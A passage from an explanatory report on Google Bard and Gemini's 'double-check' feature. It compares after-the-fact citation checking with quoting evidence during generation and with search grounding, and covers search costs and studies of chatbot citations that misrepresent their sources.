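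*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It compared methods that insert citations while writing with methods that add them to a finished draft, nearly all running on the same Llama model. On a collection of open questions, the most advanced after-the-fact method included 75% of the reference sources, compared with 37% for the method that cited while writing. Its citations were also more accurate, with a combined score of 42% against 21%.

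Results were mixed on FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify. Citing while writing scored 94% for accuracy, compared with 75% for adding citations afterwards, but it included only 27% of the reference sources, compared with 74%. Two experts from a university library also rated samples from all the collections and found that the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of the answers with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommended adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses.

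Bohnet and colleagues varied when the system searched, while Saxena and colleagues varied when it added citations. A system can search first, write its answer from the results and still add the citations in a second pass, when it can read the whole draft. Saxena and colleagues found that access to search made the largest difference whichever way a system added its citations. On FEVER, search raised the accuracy of citing while writing from 27% to 77%. Neither study measured provenance, meaning whether the model had used the sources it cited.

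GopherCite's tests included a similar comparison. Before Gopher was trained to quote, the researchers gave it search results and a few examples, and asked it to choose its own quotations for explanatory answers. Raters accepted 20.7% of these answers. When Gopher wrote just the answer and a program then attached the sentences with the most similar wording, raters accepted 42.1%. Quoting did better than this method only after Gopher was trained to do it, when raters accepted 66.9%.

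Matching by wording also finds acceptable evidence less often than people do. For the factual questions, Menick and colleagues took correct answers written by people and had a program choose the most similar sentence from the right Wikipedia article. Raters accepted 51.3% of these pairs, compared with 83.5% when people had chosen the passage. This is consistent with the Stanford researchers' finding that some of Gemini's green highlights were based on keyword matches.

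### What each method does better

The main advantage of quoting evidence is that it can correct an answer before anyone reads it. The reader doesn't have to press a button, and a short quotation takes less effort to check than a linked page. Many people never open links, as the experiment with the invented chatbot Theta showed. A system like GopherCite can also decline to answer. But developers have to collect thousands of human judgements and train the model to quote evidence.

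Checking afterwards works on text from any model, so Google could replace the model behind Bard several times and keep the button. It also gives the user something closer to a second opinion. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the models adopted the false date in 84% to 99% of the cases that the test could classify. If the page about goats had wrongly named North Africa, a system like GopherCite would probably have repeated the mistake and quoted the page as evidence. If a model had instead answered "western Asia" from memory, a later check could have shown the conflict with the page.

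This independence is only partial because language models learn largely from the web. A mistake that many websites repeat can therefore appear in both the answer and the search results.

A developer could combine the two methods by training a model to quote evidence and then running a separate search for pages that disagree with the finished answer. This would address the cherry-picking that worried Menick and colleagues, but it would require a second search.

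### Where the button came from

No available source names GopherCite or Sparrow as an origin of double-check, though both came from DeepMind and used Google Search. Google's launch notes credited Google Research and Google DeepMind but named no system, and Search Engine Land's *Google Search can now validate responses from Bard* repeated the credit without naming one. The credit to Google DeepMind is weak evidence of a link, because Google had merged DeepMind with its Brain team in April 2023 and the new name covered the work of both.

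GopherCite wrote its answer before the quotation, so the researchers could also give it a finished claim and have it add a supporting quotation. Bard's double-check button had to do something similar to highlight a statement in green. GopherCite could have helped with that, but it would not have found pages that contradicted a statement.

Bard's double-check button has a stronger link to RARR, which also checked finished text. Three RARR researchers appear to be named on Google's patent application, and Gao and colleagues had tried RARR on LaMDA, Bard's first model. But Google has not publicly confirmed that the button used RARR.

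## Why the check waits for a click, and what searching before answering changes

At the launch, Casey Newton of Platformer asked Krawczyk why Bard did not check every answer before showing it. Krawczyk said that people used Bard in many ways and often did not need a check. Few people would want to verify a poem, for example, or an email that Bard had drafted.

This is a good reason not to check poems, but it does not explain why users had to ask for a check on a history of Radiohead. Google's software could already leave text uncoloured if it was not meant to convey a fact. Two months later, Google enabled Bard to recognise a factual question and start the check by itself.

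### The automatic check for teenagers

Google opened Bard to teenagers in most countries on 16 November 2023, at first only in English. Doshi (2023) announced the day before, in *How we've created a helpful and responsible Bard experience for teens*, that double-check would run automatically the first time a teenager asked a fact-based question. Doshi, who led Google's product work on responsible AI, explained that many people, including teenagers, do not always know about hallucinations. After that first check, Google would recommend the button to teenagers to help them learn to evaluate information.

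Doshi added that the automatic check would soon run on every new user's first factual question. Google seems to have kept to this plan, because Techlicious later reported, without mentioning age, that Bard would automatically check its first factual answer to a user.

The automatic check covered only one answer. It showed new users what the colours looked like, but they had to click the button for every later question. It may have led some people to use the button who would otherwise never have tried it, though Google does not appear to have published any figures.

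### Delay and cost

Double-check may have waited for a click partly to avoid delay. According to Google's release notes, Bard gained a setting on 30 October 2023 that displayed an answer while the model was still writing it. Double-check needed the finished answer, and Spyscape's testers found that checking a long answer took another three to five seconds. Checking every answer before displaying it would have removed the benefit of the new setting. But Bard could have displayed each answer immediately and added the colours a few seconds later, so delay does not fully explain the click.

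Cost is a more likely reason, although Google did not mention it. In the Erlangen study of cancer drugs, double-check produced 2,147 highlights in 231 answers, or about 9.3 per answer. If each highlight took one search, as Krawczyk's description suggests, checking an answer took about nine searches on average.

The alternative is search grounding, in which the model retrieves web results first and writes its answer from them. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote about three queries per question this way, on questions mostly about home internet providers. In *Initial Research*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive reported an average of 10.7 queries per prompt for Gemini 3, with a range from 3 to 28, although it had forced the model to search every time.

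Google charges developers $14 per 1,000 searches when they connect a Gemini 3 model to Google Search, after 5,000 free searches a month. If one question leads to several searches, the developer pays for each. The table applies this price to the methods above and to SAFE and EAVer, the two verifiers described earlier.

| Method | Searches per answer | Estimated cost of the searches |
|---|---|---|
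| Search grounding with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | About 3 | 4 cents |
| After-the-fact check with EAVer | About 3 | 4 cents |
| Double-check, one search per highlight | About 9.3 | 13 cents |
| Search grounding with Gemini 3, search forced | 10.7 | 15 cents |
| After-the-fact check with SAFE | About 107 | $1.50 |

These estimates use the prices developers pay in 2026. Google's own costs are probably much lower because it owns the search engine. The number of searches for double-check is also uncertain. Bard may have searched for some sentences that it left uncoloured, which would raise the figure, or used one search for several highlights, which would lower it.

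The estimate leaves out the cost of running the language model, which is small by comparison. If the model reads 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) to judge each highlighted statement, reading the material for a whole answer would cost about a quarter of a cent at Google's price for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

EAVer shows that checking afterwards isn't always more expensive than searching first. The bigger difference is that the check runs only when somebody clicks the button, whereas search grounding runs whenever the model decides that a question needs it. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of questions about mental health, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned search data for 88.2% of 380 requests.

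With three searches each time, that is about 2.6 searches per question. A button that triggers 9.3 searches per click would use fewer in total if people clicked it on less than about 28% of answers. This threshold is rough because the figures come from different models and subjects. Still, an optional check could save Google money even if each check was expensive.

### How search grounding works

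Google describes the procedure in its documentation for developers who build their own products on the Gemini models. The developer switches on Google Search as a tool, and the rest is automatic:

1. The model analyses the question and decides whether a search could improve the answer.
2. If so, it writes one or more queries and runs them.
3. It reads the results and writes an answer from them.
4. The developer receives the answer, the queries and a set of annotations that link parts of the answer to web pages.

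In Google's example, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. The model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and answers in two sentences, first that Spain beat England 2–1 in the final and then that this was Spain's record fourth title. One annotation links the first sentence, characters 0 to 56 of the answer, to a page from Al Jazeera. Another links the second sentence to a page from UEFA, European football's governing body.

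An annotation contains a web address, a title and two character positions, but not the passage meant to support the sentence. A reader has to open the page and look for the passage, which GopherCite's quotations made unnecessary. A sentence can also have several annotations. In an earlier version of Google's example, the sentence about the fourth title had links to both pages. In the Stanford tests of 2024, Double-check gave a sentence at most one link.

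Google does not explain how the software matches pages with sentences. When a model cites pages it has read, its link is better evidence of where a statement came from than a double-check link, but it is not proof.

The first step can also go wrong, because a model may skip the search and answer from memory. In *Sources of Truth*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini searched the web on only 50.3% of requests. When it did not search, it still wrote substantive answers, averaging more than 1,300 characters, but gave no citations.

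### From related links to the Sources button

Bard sometimes showed sources even before double-check existed. According to Google's release notes, from 15 May 2023 users could click numbers beside some answers to see which part matched a source. But when Sametinger and colleagues at Erlangen tested Gemini in June 2024, they found no sources in its answers and had to run double-check to get any links.

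That changed on 25 July 2024, when Google began putting links to related content at the end of paragraphs in Gemini's answers. Business subscribers got them on 4 September. Google (2024) told these subscribers that the links would appear automatically in answers to "fact-seeking prompts", and presented double-check as a separate way to verify an answer. Users still had to start that check themselves.

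Gemini later listed its sources in a row below the answer. Android Authority's *Gemini could clean up how it shares sources, similar to ChatGPT* (2025) reported on 3 April that Google's Android app contained code for a replacement, a single button labelled "Sources". Google had begun to release it by 15 April. The button took up less space but put the links one click further away.

Android Authority described the links as the sources of Gemini's information. On its help page, Google describes them only as "sources and related content", which may relate to parts of the answer. Users could therefore wrongly assume that Gemini drew on every page listed, just as some took a double-check link to be the source of a statement.

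Until at least March 2026, Google also warned on that page that Gemini could get things wrong even when it showed sources, and recommended double-check for this reason.

### What searching first can correct

Searching first helps most when the model has never learned a fact or has learned an outdated version. A model trained before July 2024 has no data on who won Euro 2024, but it can look up the result. It can also copy a difficult name, such as the Latin name of the ZZ plant, from a page instead of generating a likely ending for it.

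An early error by Bard shows what a search can correct and what it can leave wrong. Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. As Techlicious pointed out, the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken one in 2004, before the Webb telescope was in space. A model that searched before answering could easily find a page about the 2004 picture. But it could also find an announcement of the Webb telescope's own first picture of such a planet and misread it as the first by any telescope. It would then give the same wrong answer with a link to a reputable source.

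The Erlangen study also suggests that search does not guarantee accuracy. Microsoft's Copilot cited web sources, most of them reliable, but its average accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 97.6% for Gemini, which cited none. The two chatbots used different models, so search may not have caused the difference.

### Citations that do not support the sentence

Researchers noticed early that AI search tools often cited pages that did not support their answers. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the tools' statements.

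Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Verified Misguidance*, covering ten models from five companies, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They then downloaded the cited pages and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge how well each page matched the sentence that cited it. They evaluated 761,495 citations in total.

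In 30.6% of cases, the sentence misrepresented the page it cited, usually by making a claim that the page did not contain. Some of these sentences may still have been true, since a model can cite the wrong page for a true claim. The rate of misrepresentation ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models.

The 30.6% can't be compared directly with the 2023 result to judge whether citations have improved, because Liu and colleagues counted statements, Seo and colleagues counted citations, and the two studies used different questions and models.

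Seo and colleagues also asked whether each page was a suitable type of source for the subject. A personal blog may be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By this measure, 27.1% of the citations were unsuitable. For most models, the rate was nearly twice as high on subjects such as health and finance as on others.

The models that cited fewer unsuitable sources tended to misrepresent more of the pages they cited. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of its citations misrepresented the page. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented the page in only 12.3% of its citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. Choosing a larger model from the same company made little difference. Google's Pro model cited unsuitable sources 3.4 percentage points less often than its Flash model, but misrepresented pages 3.1 points more often.

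These problems are hard for readers to notice because a model can give the same answer as others while misrepresenting its sources. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a medical question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation matched its page. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and between 80% and 100% of their citations misrepresented the page.

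More than 14% of the citations from each of Google's two models led to pages that had disappeared or would not open, close to the highest rate in the test (15.5%).

The questions came from subjects that require expertise and where companies have something to sell, so everyday questions may cause fewer problems. GPT-4o-mini's judgements agreed well with those of human raters. However, Seo and colleagues could download pages for only 63.2% of the citations. Many of the missing pages were on forums, and the researchers thought including them would have raised the failure rates.

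### What the model still adds from memory

A model that searches first still uses what it learned in training. Chen and Koudas looked at brands that ChatGPT, running on the small model GPT-5.4 nano, named in its answers when the question had not mentioned them. For 46% of these mentions, no cited page named the brand.

Memory also affects how a model uses the pages. Chen and Koudas gave models descriptions of five products and asked for rankings. In one version, they assigned the brand names at random and told the models the names carried no information. The same description still ranked in ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. For Gemini's model, the gap was 18 percentage points. A recommendation can therefore be biased even if every sentence in it matches its source, and checking individual sentences would not detect the bias.

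### What a separate check could still add

The simplest addition would be to compare each sentence with the page it cites, as Seo and colleagues did. This requires no new search. Reading 5,000 tokens of the cited page for each of nine sentences would cost a little over one cent at the Flash-Lite price. The check could catch many sentences whose claim is not on the cited page, and some that misread the page. It would not catch a false claim copied correctly from the page.

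A check has to search again to find copied errors, as double-check did. Searching again would help little if Google Search returned the same pages, but Chen and Koudas found that this may happen less than one would expect. They ran Gemini's own queries through the public version of Google and looked for the pages Gemini had cited. Only 5.6% were among the first ten results, and 93% were not among the first 50, although Gemini gets its results from Google Search.

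Google did not disclose whether double-check used the public ranking or the results from its search grounding. If double-check used the public ranking, it would mostly have compared a grounded answer with pages that Gemini had not cited. The public ranking and the grounding results probably draw on the same index, since a page can be in the index without reaching the first 50 results for a query. Chen and Koudas studied commercial questions and a small model, so the overlap could be larger for a question with one obvious source, such as the result of a football final.

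Different pages are not independent evidence if they have copied the same mistake. The user could then see a sentence highlighted in green with links to two pages that contain the same wrong number.

The wording of the second query also matters, because a search for the sentence itself is likely to return the page Gemini copied. The software could reduce this risk by searching with a question instead, as RARR did, and by ignoring any page the answer already cites. Google did not disclose whether double-check did either.
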